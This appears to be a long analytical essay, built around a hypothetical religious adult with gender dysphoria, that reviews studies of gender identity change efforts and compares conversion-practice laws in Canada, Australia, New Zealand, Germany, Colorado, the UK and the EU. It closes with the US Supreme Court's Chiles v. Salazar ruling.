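The Wheaton interviews include people much more like her, but all of them came through a single ministry. To see how much the source of a sample can matter, suppose 100 adults with dysphoria decide for religious reasons to live as their birth sex. Ten years later, 40 are doing well and 60 are not. Many have drifted towards groups that suit how things turned out:

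| Where researchers look | Doing well | Not doing well | Share doing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who made the choice | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| A ministry that supports the choice | 30 | 6 | 83% |
| A transgender organisation | 2 | 30 | 6% |

A researcher who recruits through the ministry will report that most such people thrive, and one who recruits through the transgender organisation will report that hardly any do. Both can count accurately and still be far from the true figure. A larger sample from the same place would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. This selection bias affects research on every side of the subject.

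To avoid it, researchers would have to enrol believers when they first choose to live as their birth sex, keep in touch with those who change their minds or leave their churches, and compare them with similar people who transition. None of the studies described here did that, so they can't show what proportion of people in Anna's position find that life bearable, or whether a firm religious reason makes it easier.

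They give a few hints about what might help. In the study of patients' past records, people had better gender-related wellbeing if their families, friends and partners supported them, and worse if they coped by avoiding their problems. Poor wellbeing could partly cause the avoidance, since avoiding problems is tempting when someone feels awful. Still, it would be unwise to build Anna's plan on never mentioning or thinking about her dysphoria. She can also have ordinary treatment for depression or anxiety, whatever she decides about her gender.

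### Attempts to change gender identity

The best-known study of harm, *Association Between Recalled Exposure to Gender Identity Conversion Efforts and Psychological Distress* (Turban, Beckwith and colleagues, 2020), also uses the 2015 survey. It covers the 19,741 respondents who had ever spoken to a professional about their gender identity. About one in five of them (3,869) said that a professional, such as a psychologist or religious adviser, had tried to make them identify only with their birth sex.

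Those who said yes had 1.56 times the odds of severe distress in the past month and 2.27 times the odds of ever having attempted suicide, compared with people who had spoken to a professional but recalled no effort to change their gender identity. If 40 in every 100 people in the comparison group had attempted suicide, the second ratio would mean about 60 in every 100 among those who recalled a change effort. For people who recalled one from before the age of ten, the odds ratio for attempted suicide was 4.15, but that figure concerns adults' efforts to change children's gender identity. Outcomes didn't differ significantly between people who recalled efforts by religious advisers and those who recalled efforts by secular professionals.

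D'Angelo, Syrulnik and colleagues (2020), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, agree that coercive attempts to change gender identity have no place in health care, but they reject the study as evidence about psychotherapy. They write for the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, which later commissioned the McMaster review. Their first criticism is that the survey recruited its respondents through transgender advocacy groups. They compare these respondents with the transgender respondents in a government health survey that sampled the population at random. In the advocacy-based survey, 42% were aged 18 to 24, against 22% in the government survey, and 47% had completed college or technical school, against 14%. The advocacy-based survey also excluded people who had stopped identifying as transgender, some of whom might have found such therapy helpful.

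Their second complaint is that the question doesn't show whether a person asked for the help or somebody forced it on them, how long it lasted, or whether the professional used shame or threats. D'Angelo and colleagues think some respondents may have been describing a routine assessment before hormones, which a patient desperate for treatment could easily experience as an attempt to stop them.

They also point out that nobody knows what the respondents' mental health was like beforehand. Suppose a severely depressed man tells a clinician he wants to transition, and the clinician insists on treating the depression first. Years later he might remember this as an attempt to stop him being trans. The survey would then link a change effort with poor mental health, although the depression came first.

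The most serious of these criticisms is that information about earlier mental health is missing, which means the odds ratios can't be read as the size of an effect. The criticism about routine assessments is weaker. The survey question describes someone trying to make a person identify *only* with their birth sex. That would be a strong description of an ordinary appointment, so such cases seem unlikely to account for most of the 3,869. D'Angelo and colleagues also call it implausible that a change effort would cause serious mental illness, which the distress scale's cut-off is designed to detect. But the scale measures recent distress, which a humiliating experience could worsen without causing an illness such as schizophrenia.

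The suicide figures are also disputed. *Transporting the Burden of Justification*, which defends the findings, says that people who recalled a change effort had 59% higher odds of a suicide attempt in the past year. D'Angelo and colleagues say that the two groups didn't differ significantly on past-year attempts. Both can be true, because far fewer people attempt suicide in any one year than in a lifetime, so an estimate can point towards harm and still be too imprecise to rule out chance.

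*Transporting the Burden of Justification* makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on settling that dispute. It puts the burden of proof on people who offer change efforts, who would have to show that their methods do far better than the alternatives. The available studies associate those methods with worse outcomes, so the burden looks very hard to meet. By contrast, *Reducing Disparities and Improving Mental Health for Transgender Persons*, a recent review, claims "robust evidence for a causal association" between change efforts and depression, trauma and suicidality, but surveys that ask people once about their past can't establish causation.

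A later study, *Conversion practice recall and mental health symptoms* (Tran et al., 2024), addressed some of the weaknesses. It used data from 4,426 sexual and gender minority adults in the United States, 1,923 of them transgender or gender-diverse. Participants reported any conversion practice in one questionnaire and their current symptoms in a later one. The researchers adjusted for childhood circumstances and tested how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain away the results. They judged the results moderately robust.

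People who recalled a practice aimed only at gender identity scored 3.24 points higher for depression than those who recalled none, on the same 27-point scale used in the Melbourne trial. That group had only 43 people, though, and the plausible range for the difference was about 1 to 5.5 points. Another 42 people, who recalled practices aimed at both gender identity and sexual orientation, had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and more suicidality. According to Healio's *‘Unethical’ conversion therapy tied to ‘poor mental health’* (2024), the researchers couldn't tell how the frequency or length of the practices mattered, and some participants may have misremembered what happened. More than half of the practices aimed at gender identity came from mental health practitioners or organisations.

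These studies don't prove that attempts to change gender identity cause harm, but they make it reasonably likely, and they give no sign that the attempts work. That is sufficient reason for an assistant not to design a programme that claims to make an adult feel female.

Professional bodies have reached the same conclusion. The American Psychological Association's 2021 resolution uses the term "gender identity change efforts" for techniques meant to bring a person's gender identity, gender expression or related traits into line with behaviour stereotypically associated with their birth sex. The American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on Conversion Therapy and LGBTQ+ Patients* (2024) also mentions gender expression alongside identity. Judging by the surveys above, neither body had a study that tested help with expression separately from attempts to change identity. The evidence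 therefore supports their opposition to attempts to change identity more firmly than any extension of that opposition to help with expression.

### Whether the surveys cover chosen restraint

If a friend had helped Anna choose a skirt and never questioned how she felt, she would probably have answered no to the question in the 2015 survey. If her pastor had told her to stop calling herself transgender, she would probably have answered yes. The question is about pressure on identity, so it comes closer to the distinction in this debate than its critics acknowledge. But it doesn't isolate people who chose to restrain their expression and kept their identity. They could be anywhere in the comparison group, among thousands who had supportive therapy and went on to transition. The categories that Tran and colleagues used don't isolate them either.

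Other researchers group expression with identity. Blais, Cannas Aghedu and colleagues (2022), in *Sexual orientation and gender identity and expression conversion exposure and their correlates*, surveyed 3,261 people in Quebec about attempts to change orientation, identity or expression. *Cisheteronormativity, Conversion Therapy, and Identity Among Sexual and Gender Minority People* defines change efforts to include denying or suppressing an identity, and describes them as part of a wider effort to discourage minority identities and behaviour, whether or not anyone intends a change. *Conversion Practices in Eating Disorder Treatment* also includes suppression, and says practitioners can carry out conversion covertly by denying or delaying gender-affirming medical care.

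These definitions are broad for a good reason. A teenager whose parents burn her clothes and forbid her to mention her gender may be harmed whether or not they expect her feelings to change. But as worded, the definitions don't separate restraint that someone chose from restraint that others imposed. A study that uses them could find serious harm on average, but this wouldn't show either way whether a woman who asked for help with her wardrobe is harmed.

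Research on sexual orientation has had the same problem. Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues (2026), in *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination*, followed current and former Latter-day Saints from 2022 to 2024. Their team, which included Yarhouse, deliberately combined religious and non-religious researchers with different politics. They published their plan in advance and tracked people over time, which makes the study stronger than a survey of memories. Of the 315 people with full data on change efforts, 43 were trying to change their sexuality in 2022 or had stopped within the previous year. Two years later, only 16 of those 43 were trying or had stopped within the previous year.

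Those who were trying, or had just stopped, were more depressed at the start, scoring 9.7 against 6.9 for the rest. Two years later the scores were 7.8 and 5.9. Both groups had improved and the gap had narrowed, though it remained, so the figures don't show that the attempts made anyone's depression worse. The groups were about equally suicidal both times. They also didn't differ in how their attractions changed, which is what the 2009 task force would have predicted. The study had lost 43% of its original participants by 2024, and nobody knows how they fared.

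Lefevor and colleagues asked how much time people had spent trying to "reduce, change, and/or eliminate" their same-sex attractions, behaviours or orientation, and gave self-control as one example of a method. A man who was at peace with being gay but stayed celibate and a man who prayed every night to become straight could both truthfully have reported years of trying. Because the study combined them, it can't show whether celibacy is harmful.

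An earlier survey by Lefevor and others, published in 2019, did treat celibate people as a separate group. On average, they were less satisfied with their lives than people in same-sex relationships. But the celibate people were also single, and single people may be less satisfied for reasons unrelated to religion or sexual restraint. Defenders of support for celibacy already argue mostly from an adult's right to decide, so they can't reject Anna's plan merely because nobody has shown it will make her happy.

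### What Anna can be told

If Anna asks whether testosterone would help her, the assistant can say that it relieved depression and some dysphoria within three months in one small trial of adults who wanted it, and that the longer-term evidence is weaker. It should add that, as far as anyone knows, those adults didn't share her religious objection. If she has never wanted hormones, the trial has little relevance to her.

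Some people may have told her that she will become suicidal if she doesn't transition, and others that people who obey God's design find peace. The assistant shouldn't repeat either claim as a prediction. Studies have linked untreated dysphoria with suicidal thoughts among people who want treatment, which is a good reason to make a safety plan, but they don't show how high her own risk is. A ministry's success stories may be sincere, but they omit people who left the ministry.

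If she hopes to stop feeling male, the assistant can tell her that it knows of no reliable method, that people who recall someone trying to change their gender identity have worse mental health on average, and that researchers still disagree about how much of that difference the attempts caused. It shouldn't tell her that wearing a skirt by choice carries the same risk, because the surveys didn't measure that.

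Her own experience over the first few months will be more informative than the research, which can't predict how she will fare. She could fill in a short depression questionnaire once a month and show her clinician the scores.

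## How conversion-practice laws classify the help

A therapist or pastor who is willing to help Anna also has to consider whether the help is legal. In some places it clearly is. In others, lawmakers have defined conversion practices so broadly that helping her choose a skirt might count as one. Five features of a statute make most of the difference:

1. Some laws cover suppression as well as change. Anna isn't asking anyone to make her feel female, so a ban on change alone might not affect her.
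2. Some laws name gender expression. Under those, help with clothes and manner can be illegal even if her gender identity stays the same.
3. Some laws let consenting adults have help that would be illegal for a child.
4. Some laws bind only licensed professionals, while others bind everyone, including pastors.
5. Most laws exempt certain kinds of help, such as coping skills, identity exploration or statements of religious belief.

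Suppose Anna asks for practical help with women's clothes, using her birth name and getting through bad days. She chose the plan herself, and neither she nor the helper is trying to change how she feels.

### Canada and Victoria

Section 320.101 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* defines conversion therapy as a practice, treatment or service with any of six aims:

| | Change | Repression |
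|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | Making someone heterosexual | Repressing or reducing non-heterosexual attraction or sexual behaviour |
| Gender identity | Making someone cisgender | Repressing an identity that isn't cisgender |
| Gender expression | Making it conform to birth sex | Repressing or reducing expression that doesn't conform to birth sex |

Canada's definition of conversion therapy covers sexual behaviour as well as attraction, so it appears to include a counselling programme designed to help gay men stay celibate. It also covers gender expression separately from gender identity, so it appears to include a programme designed to help Anna dress and act as a woman. The distinction between behaviour and orientation therefore seems to have little legal force in Canada, and comparing Anna with a celibate gay man doesn't help her defenders if helping him is also a crime.

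The word "designed" leaves some room for argument. A church that runs a chastity course for all its unmarried members could say that it didn't design the course to reduce non-heterosexual behaviour in particular, but that would be harder to claim if the course were only for gay men.

The Code also exempts help that relates to exploring or developing "an integrated personal identity", provided the help isn't based on an assumption that one orientation, identity or expression is preferable to another. Anna's plan rests on a preference, because she believes God wants her to live as a woman, but her therapist may not share it. It's unclear whether a service is "based on" an assumption that only the client holds, and there seems to be no reported ruling on a case like hers. A therapist who would have helped her just as readily to live as a man would have a much better argument that the exemption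 applies than one who advertised help for Christians to return to living as their birth sex.

The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code (conversion therapy)* (2021), which added the definition to the Code, also made it an offence to promote or advertise conversion therapy. The main offence, causing another person to undergo it, carries a sentence of up to five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove harm, and it is no defence that the client consented or that the service was free of charge.

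Canadian lawmakers first proposed a narrower law. According to ARPA Canada, a Reformed Christian advocacy group that opposes the present law, a 2020 bill would have protected only minors and adults who hadn't agreed to the therapy. Anna could have had the help she wanted under that bill, even though it already covered sexual behaviour. Its successor added gender expression, but neither bill became law. The version that passed in late 2021 removed the exemption for consenting adults, and it went through both houses unanimously without committee review.

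The Australian state of Victoria reaches a similar result less directly. Its *Change or Suppression (Conversion) Practices Prohibition Act 2021* defines a change or suppression practice as conduct directed at someone because of their sexual orientation or gender identity, for the purpose of changing or suppressing it or getting them to do so. The definition applies whether or not the person consents, and it doesn't mention clothes or sexual behaviour.

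But the Act takes its meaning of "gender identity" from Victoria's equal opportunity law, which it amended at the same time. The amended meaning includes expressions of gender such as "dress, speech, mannerisms, names and personal references", and that of "sexual orientation" includes sexual relations as well as attraction. So getting Anna to give up men's clothes could count as suppressing her gender identity, and getting a gay man to give up sex could count as suppressing his orientation. A pastor who read only the main definition might miss this and conclude that he could safely help with conduct.

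When Jill Hennessy, then the state's Attorney-General, introduced the bill in 2020, she described someone asking a religious leader for advice about same-sex attraction. The leader tells them they are broken and should live a celibate life in order to change or suppress the attraction. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Focused Review of How the Change or Suppression Practices Ban Is Working* (2026) quotes this example. Hennessy considered it a prohibited practice and contrasted it with a leader only explaining that the faith regards such feelings as contrary to its teachings.

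Neither example describes a man who has already chosen celibacy, asks his pastor to help him keep to it and is never told he is broken. Defenders of celibacy support care most about his case, which is also the closest to Anna's. The Act doesn't define "suppress" either, and the commission's summary uses "hide" instead. Anna would benefit from a court reading "suppress" as "hide" if she wore a dress but told her friends about her dysphoria, because she would be hiding very little.

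The Act exempts conduct that supports or affirms a person's gender identity or sexual orientation, and lists helping someone with their coping skills, social support or identity exploration as examples. If help with coping is exempt only when it also affirms the person's gender identity, the exemption may not cover a pastor who teaches Anna a breathing exercise so that she can bear to wear a dress.

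The regulator seems to favour this narrower reading. In *For people of faith, professionals and other communities*, the Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission describes the exemption as covering coping skills "to be their authentic self", a phrase that isn't in that part of the Act. It also says that trying to change or suppress someone's identity is illegal "even if they ask for help". Anna could reply that living by her deepest convictions is authentic, which is roughly what the American Psychological Association's task force meant by telic congruence. The guidance doesn't address that possibility and isn't binding law.

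Victorian courts have not resolved any of this. In February 2026, the Victorian Law Reform Commission reported that no court had considered the Act in any detail and nobody had been prosecuted under it. The regulator had received 14 reports since the Act took effect in 2022. A helper is much more likely to hear from the regulator than from the police, because the main criminal offences require injury. If a practice injures someone, including by harming their mental health, a helper who was negligent about that risk could face up to five years in prison, or ten if the injury is serious. The commission was due to finish its review by 28 August 2026, but its page *Change or suppression practices ban* (2026) doesn't say when the report will be tabled in parliament.

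### New Zealand and New South Wales

The New Zealand Parliament's *Conversion Practices Prohibition Legislation Act 2022* covers practices, treatments and sustained efforts intended to change or suppress a person's sexual orientation, gender identity or gender expression. It doesn't mention sexual behaviour, so a pastor who helps a gay man stay celibate can argue that he isn't trying to change or suppress the man's orientation. That argument is much weaker in Anna's case, because the definition includes gender expression. The celibacy defence may therefore work in New Zealand law but not extend to gender.

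The Act's examples suggest that lawmakers had harsher practices in mind than helping someone shop for clothes. They include using shame or coercion to encourage gender-conforming behaviour, encouraging a person to believe that their gender expression needs changing because it is a defect or disorder, and carrying out a prayer-based practice intended to change or suppress one of the protected traits. A friend who helps Anna find a comfortable skirt does none of these things, but the definition is wider than the examples and may still cover the friend's help.

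New Zealand's Act has a separate exemption for facilitating someone's coping skills, so the helper doesn't have to show that the help also affirms a gender identity. A plan for getting through a difficult Sunday therefore looks legal. The Act also exempts providing "acceptance, support, or understanding", and Anna's pastor might say that helping with clothes is support. But if everything a willing client asked for counted as support, the exemption would cancel most of the ban, so a court would probably read it more narrowly. The country's lawyers asked for a clearer definition while the bill was before a parliamentary committee, as the New Zealand Law Society reported in *Greater clarity required for Conversion Practices legislation*.

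In New Zealand, it is a crime to perform a conversion practice on someone who is under 18 or lacks the capacity to make decisions about their health. For other adults, it is a crime only if it causes serious harm and the helper knew it would or was reckless about the risk. Consent is not a defence to either charge, but a prosecution needs the Attorney-General's approval. The country's human rights law separately makes it unlawful to perform a conversion practice on anyone else, with no exception for consenting adults, so a helper could face a complaint even if Anna had asked for the help and come to no harm.

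A court is more likely to accept the distinction between behaviour and orientation in New South Wales. The state's *Conversion Practices Ban Act 2024* covers practices, treatments and sustained efforts aimed at changing or suppressing sexual orientation or gender identity. Its definitions of those two terms don't mention sexual relations, dress or mannerisms. Victoria's definitions, enacted three years earlier, include all three, so a court might infer that New South Wales left them out on purpose. But it could equally decide that stopping someone from expressing an identity is a way of suppressing it.

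The exemptions also suit Anna better. A person may genuinely facilitate someone's coping skills, development or identity exploration "to meet the individual's needs", and Anna's needs, as she sees them, include living by her faith. A believer may express a religious principle, in prayer or otherwise, and say that people ought to follow it, unless this is part of an effort to change or suppress someone's orientation or identity. General requirements for membership or leadership of a religious community aren't conversion practices, so her church could probably keep a dress code.

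Official guidance on the Act varies in tone. In *Conversion practices*, Anti-Discrimination NSW, the state regulator, warns that the ban applies even when someone asks for help. It says conversion practices can include "subtle and repeated messages" that people can change or suppress their orientation or identity through faith or effort. NSW Police reassures readers in a factsheet that the Act doesn't ban seeking guidance through prayer. Freedom for Faith, a Christian legal group, complains that the regulator intends to enforce the Act more widely than the government promised.

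The Act gives each side some support. A pastor can tell Anna that Christians ought to live as their birth sex, which is the kind of statement the group wants to protect. If he repeated it every week as part of a programme to suppress her gender identity, he would lose the exemption, so the regulator has a reason to examine repeated messages. The Act doesn't make clear whether he would lose it if Anna had asked for weekly encouragement to keep a rule she already believed in. The ban took effect in April 2025, and as of February 2026 Victoria's law reform body knew of no prosecutions under the laws of any other Australian state or territory.

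### Germany and Colorado

Germany's 2020 law covers treatments aimed at changing or suppressing someone's sexual orientation or self-perceived gender identity. It prohibits them for everyone under 18, and for adults only if their consent is defective, for example because of coercion, threats or deception. Anna is 29, so she may ask for help and receive it.

A German court would have to examine how she came to agree. If her pastor threatened to expel her, or a therapist told her that her dysphoria would disappear after a year of wearing dresses, her consent might not be valid. The ethical case for celibacy support similarly requires that the person face no ultimatum and hear no false promise.

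Colorado's 2019 law, the subject of the US Supreme Court's *Chiles* ruling, defines conversion therapy as an attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, "including efforts to change behaviors or gender expressions". The definition also covers efforts to eliminate or reduce same-sex attraction. The wording leaves some doubt about whether work on behaviour counts if it isn't meant to change orientation or identity. This doesn't affect Anna, because the law applies only to licensed mental health professionals, including psychiatrists, who treat clients under 18.

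The six laws differ as follows:

| Law | Covers suppression? | Conduct named in its definitions | Consenting adults | Whom it binds | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Sexual behaviour and gender expression | No exception | Anyone, if the help is a practice, treatment or service | Identity exploration that doesn't assume one outcome is preferable |
| Victoria | Yes | Sexual relations and gender expression | No exception | Any person or organisation | Affirming support, including coping skills; necessary health services |
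| New Zealand | Yes | Gender expression | No exception; a crime only if it causes serious harm | Any person | Coping skills, support, bare statements of belief, appropriate health care |
| New South Wales | Yes | None | No exception; a crime only if it causes substantial harm or endangers life | Any person or organisation | Coping skills, statements of belief, clinically appropriate health care |
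| Germany | Yes | None | Allowed if consent is valid | Any person | Hormones and surgery that express a person's gender identity |
| Colorado | Reducing same-sex attraction | Behaviour and gender expression | Not covered | Licensed mental health professionals | Coping, identity exploration, help with transition |

### Anna with a psychologist, and with a pastor

Anna might take the same request to a licensed psychologist or to her pastor, who would meet her weekly for free.

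| Law | Psychologist | Pastor |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Help with clothes and manner appears to be illegal. Help with distress is safer. | Unclear. An informal arrangement may not be a "practice, treatment or service". |
| Victoria | Unclear. Legal if the psychologist reasonably judges it necessary to provide a health service. | Explaining the church's teaching is legal. Coaching her in dress or manner is risky. |
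| New Zealand | Probably legal if it meets professional standards. | Help with coping is legal. Help with clothes is unclear. |
| New South Wales | Probably legal if it is clinically appropriate and follows professional rules. | Arguably legal if it genuinely meets her needs, though the regulator might disagree. |
| Germany | Legal if her consent is valid. | Legal if her consent is valid. |
| Colorado | Legal under this law, because she is an adult. | Legal under this law, because she is an adult and he isn't licensed. |

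In Canada, the pastor may be at less legal risk than the psychologist. According to Canadian Legal FAQs, a public information site, a practice, treatment or service means an established or formal intervention that is generally offered to the public or part of it. A psychologist's sessions easily fit that description. A pastor who chats with Anna over coffee about what to wear to a wedding probably isn't providing such a service, but he probably would be if he turned those conversations into a twelve-week course for dysphoric church members.

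In New Zealand and the two Australian states the psychologist is usually safer, because each law exempts health professionals but not clergy as such. In New Zealand the psychologist has to consider the help appropriate, and in New South Wales they have to consider it clinically appropriate. In Victoria the help has to be necessary, in the psychologist's reasonable judgement, to provide a health service or meet a legal or professional duty. Treating the panic attacks Anna has before church would probably meet Victoria's standard, but practising a feminine walk with her probably wouldn't, unless the psychologist could explain how it served her health.

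The phrase "reasonable professional judgement" is in dispute. The Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that a review in the Australian Capital Territory questioned whether it would protect someone whose views were out of date or unusual in their profession. Tasmania's law reform body thought the phrase might be too subjective. In *Re Devin*, a 2025 family court case about puberty blockers for a child, expert witnesses and the child's father said uncertainty over Victoria's Act might discourage professionals from treating children with gender issues. Anna is an adult, but a cautious psychologist in Melbourne might turn her away for the same reason.

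New Zealand and New South Wales also require the professional to follow ethical standards, so gender expression could matter even in New South Wales, where the law's definition leaves it out. A complaints body there could rely on WPATH's recommendation against therapy to change lived gender expression, and decide that the psychologist had broken professional standards and so lost the exemption. The psychologist would then have to argue that helping Anna carry out her own decision isn't therapy of that kind. The New South Wales exemption covers only registered health practitioners, and Australia doesn't register counsellors, so someone who calls herself a therapist may not have it.

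The pastor has to rely mainly on the exemptions for support and belief. Victoria's regulator accepts that he can preach a sermon that states a general belief, or explain a religious view of relationships, but says either could become unlawful if he directed it at a particular person to change or suppress their identity. Helping Anna shop for clothes is directed at one person. His legal position would be stronger if he listened to her, kept her company on bad days and let her choose her own clothes.

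**Anna's own identity.** Anna's legal position could be much better if she identifies as a woman despite her dysphoria. Victoria and New Zealand both exempt helping people to express their gender identity, and a skirt would then express hers. If she feels that she is a man, a suit would express her identity and a skirt might suppress it. The same law could therefore classify the same help from the same pastor differently for two women. In New South Wales, a pastor who set out to suppress a male identity that Anna didn't have would still be engaging in a conversion practice, and couldn't escape liability by being mistaken about her identity.

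If she asked for help to stop feeling male, the law would be clearer. A programme with that aim would clearly meet the Canadian, Victorian, New Zealand and New South Wales definitions, whoever ran it, unless a health exemption applied. A responsible psychologist could not easily claim an exemption for a method without good evidence. In Germany an adult could still consent to such a programme, and Colorado's law would still not apply to a 29-year-old, but being legal there wouldn't make the programme wise to offer.

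### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The United Kingdom has no specific ban on conversion practices, although Theresa May first promised one as prime minister in 2018. In June 2026 the government published a draft Conversion Practices Bill for England and Wales. According to LBC's *Jail time and fines for abusive conversion practices under proposed new law* (2026), the bill would criminalise abuse that seriously harms a person and is intended to change their sexual orientation or transgender identity. The maximum penalty would be five years in prison. Courts could also make orders to protect people at risk, as they already can for forced marriage.

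The bill is much narrower than the Canadian or Victorian laws because it applies only where there is abuse. The government said the bill would not criminalise expressing beliefs about LGBT people or having exploratory conversations about someone's identity, and that legitimate health care would be exempt. It very probably wouldn't cover a psychologist or pastor who kindly helped Anna with her clothes. It might cover one who humiliated her until she put on a dress, but prosecutors would still have to show that he was trying to change her identity and not just her clothes.

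The government's summary, quoted in GCN's *UK government publishes long-awaited draft bill to ban conversion practices*, describes the harm slightly more broadly, as "serious harm, alarm or distress". Distress could be easier to prove than serious injury, so the final wording will matter.

Campaigners disagree about how the draft treats consent. Gendered Intelligence, a British trans charity, writes in *Conversion Practices Ban 101* that the bill has no loopholes for consent, parents or religion, though the charity wants other loopholes closed. Jayne Ozanne, a longtime campaigner for a ban, welcomed the draft but told GCN that she was still concerned about consent and about prayers to stop someone being gay. The lack of a consent exception would affect Anna less under the draft than it does in Canada, because help she had freely asked for would rarely be abusive.

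The bill was still in pre-legislative scrutiny in the autumn of 2026, and Parliament had not voted on it. The government website now labels the Office for Equality and Opportunity's *Draft equality impact assessment* (2026) as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so different ministers will have to decide whether to go ahead with the bill.

The European Union has no ban either. In 2025 a European Citizens' Initiative calling for one collected more than a million signatures, which obliges the European Commission to respond but not to propose a law. Several member states have passed national bans, which differ as much as those elsewhere. Spain prohibits programmes meant to change someone's orientation, identity or gender expression, even if the person consents. France punishes repeated conduct aimed at changing or repressing someone's orientation or gender identity if it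 damages their health. Anna could therefore legally attend a programme in Berlin that would be illegal in Madrid, and in Paris its legality might depend on whether it harmed her health.

### Whether the exemptions for transition are one-sided

All six laws make some allowance for help with transition. Victoria and New Zealand exempt help for someone undergoing or considering a transition. Colorado exempts help for someone undergoing one. Canada mentions transition as an example of developing an integrated identity. New South Wales lists help with transition among its examples of legitimate health services, and Germany exempts hormones and surgery that express a person's own sense of gender.

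Critics complain that these exemptions favour one outcome. If Anna asked a Melbourne psychologist to help her live as a man, the Act would clearly protect the psychologist. If she asked for help to live as a woman, the psychologist would have to work out whether a health exemption applied. A psychologist who wanted to avoid trouble would find the first request easier to discuss. Women's Forum Australia (2026) told Victoria's reviewers that the state should remove gender identity from the definition and give more protection to doctors, parents and counsellors. That would solve Anna's problem, but it would leave adults and children without this law's protection against coercive attempts to change their gender identity.

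Canada's law is the most openly one-directional, banning attempts to make someone cisgender but not attempts to make someone transgender. The requirement not to assume that one identity is preferable affects only people whose work might fall within the definition, although it is worded neutrally. A clinician who assumed that every dysphoric patient should transition wouldn't need the exemption, because encouraging transition isn't one of the six prohibited aims.

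Legislators have a serious reply in the preamble that the House of Commons of Canada adopted in 2021, which states that conversion therapy spreads the myth that being heterosexual or cisgender is preferable. On this view, someone who helps with transition is helping the person live by the gender identity they already have, not changing it. Conversion therapy starts from the belief that the identity is wrong, which is why lawmakers single it out. The studies of people who recall conversion attempts have weaknesses, but they also give lawmakers more reason to worry about pressure to be cisgender than about pressure to transition.

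Supporters of the bans also deny that the laws stop people talking. In the debate on Canada's earlier bill, according to openparliament.ca's summary, they pointed out that the bill didn't prohibit good-faith counselling or the exploration of identity, including conversations with parents and pastors. Some laws go further and protect advice that might lead a person away from transition. In New South Wales, one example of protected conduct is a practitioner genuinely advising someone about the possible effects of gender-affirming treatment. French law protects people who only urge someone considering medical transition, especially a young person, to be cautious.

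The reply justifies treating attempts to change identity differently from help with transition, but it is less convincing about expression. If Anna can feel male and still decide to wear a skirt, the person who helps her isn't telling her that her identity is wrong. Under Canada's definition, it may not matter that the plan was her own or that nobody shamed her into it. Lawmakers could reasonably fear that some people who ask for this help are repeating what a parent or pastor told them to want. Germany addresses that fear by looking at whether the adult consented, so Anna could still get help. But someone who gave in to years of quiet family pressure might find it very hard to prove afterwards that she hadn't really agreed.

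## The Chiles ruling, and whether the laws reach an AI assistant

The complaint that conversion-practice laws favour one outcome has become a constitutional argument in the United States. Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices accepted it in *Chiles v. Salazar* on 31 March 2026, holding that Colorado's 2019 ban discriminates by viewpoint when the state applies it to a counsellor who only talks with her clients.

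The ruling doesn't decide whether anyone may help Anna, because she is an adult talking to software, not a minor seeing a licensed counsellor. But it limits how American states can write these laws, and Colorado has already rewritten its own in a way relevant to the distinction between behaviour and orientation.

### What the justices decided

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado Springs. She told the courts that she starts with no goals of her own and helps clients pursue theirs. Some are content with their orientation and gender identity and want help with their families. Others want to reduce unwanted attractions, change their sexual behaviour or "grow in the experience of harmony" with their bodies. The last phrase could describe Anna's plan, but it could also mean changing gender identity, and Chiles's lawyers did speak of helping a client "realign" identity with sex. Under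 the 2019 law she risked a fine of up to $5,000 and the loss of her licence, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rules against Colorado's conversion therapy ban on First Amendment grounds*.

The lower courts had treated talk therapy as professional conduct that happens to involve speech. On that view, Colorado only had to show that its law was rationally related to a legitimate aim, which is an easy test to pass.

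Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, disagreed. He reasoned that Chiles only speaks, and that the state can't turn her words into conduct by calling them treatment. He compared her with a man whom California charged with disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan about the draft. People often disturb the peace by brawling, but this man had only displayed words. Gorsuch also found that Colorado's law favoured one view, because it let Chiles support a client who was transitioning but not help one who wanted to change in the other direction. The law therefore had to meet strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, which requires the state to prove that a restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

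Colorado argued that states have always regulated medical care. Gorsuch replied that licensing laws traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications, and that patients who sue for malpractice must prove an injury. He also recalled that the American Psychiatric Association once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. On Colorado's reasoning, a state could have stopped counsellors from affirming gay clients at that time.

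Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed but added a short opinion. She wrote that the opposite law, one banning therapy that affirms a young person's orientation or gender identity, would fail for the same reason. She added that a law restricting what counsellors say on a subject, without favouring a side, would raise "a different and more difficult question". The law professor Michael Dorf, quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Supreme Court Reverses Ruling Upholding Colorado Conversion Therapy Ban, Experts Question Decision* (2026), thinks Kagan and Sotomayor, both liberals, voted for Chiles because a win for Colorado might have let conservative states ban supportive talk therapy.

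Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented alone. She argued that talk therapy is a medical treatment delivered in words, and that a state which bans a harmful treatment restricts speech only incidentally. She said standards of care always favour some views over others, so a state may stop a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less while allowing the opposite advice. She added that patients can't easily judge a treatment for themselves, so they rely on a licence as a sign that the care meets professional standards. She answered the worry that professional opinion changes by saying that legislatures can change the law when it does.

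The dietician example is a hard case for the majority. Its best answer is probably that an injured patient can still sue. A lawsuit comes only after the patient has been harmed, but relying on lawsuits avoids letting officials decide in advance which advice a counsellor may give.

Neither side relied on the distinction between behaviour and orientation. The majority's reasoning protects talk aimed at changing attraction as fully as talk aimed at changing conduct, so Anna's defenders can't cite *Chiles* to support treating the two differently. Her religious motive wouldn't help them much either, because *Chiles* was formally a free-speech case and not a religion case, as the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) pointed out.

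### The aftermath

The Court left it to the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny to Colorado's law, and didn't strike the law down itself. In *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*, Howe (2026) thought the Court had strongly hinted that the ban would fail. The ruling didn't cast doubt on bans on physical methods such as electric shocks, which Chiles didn't challenge.

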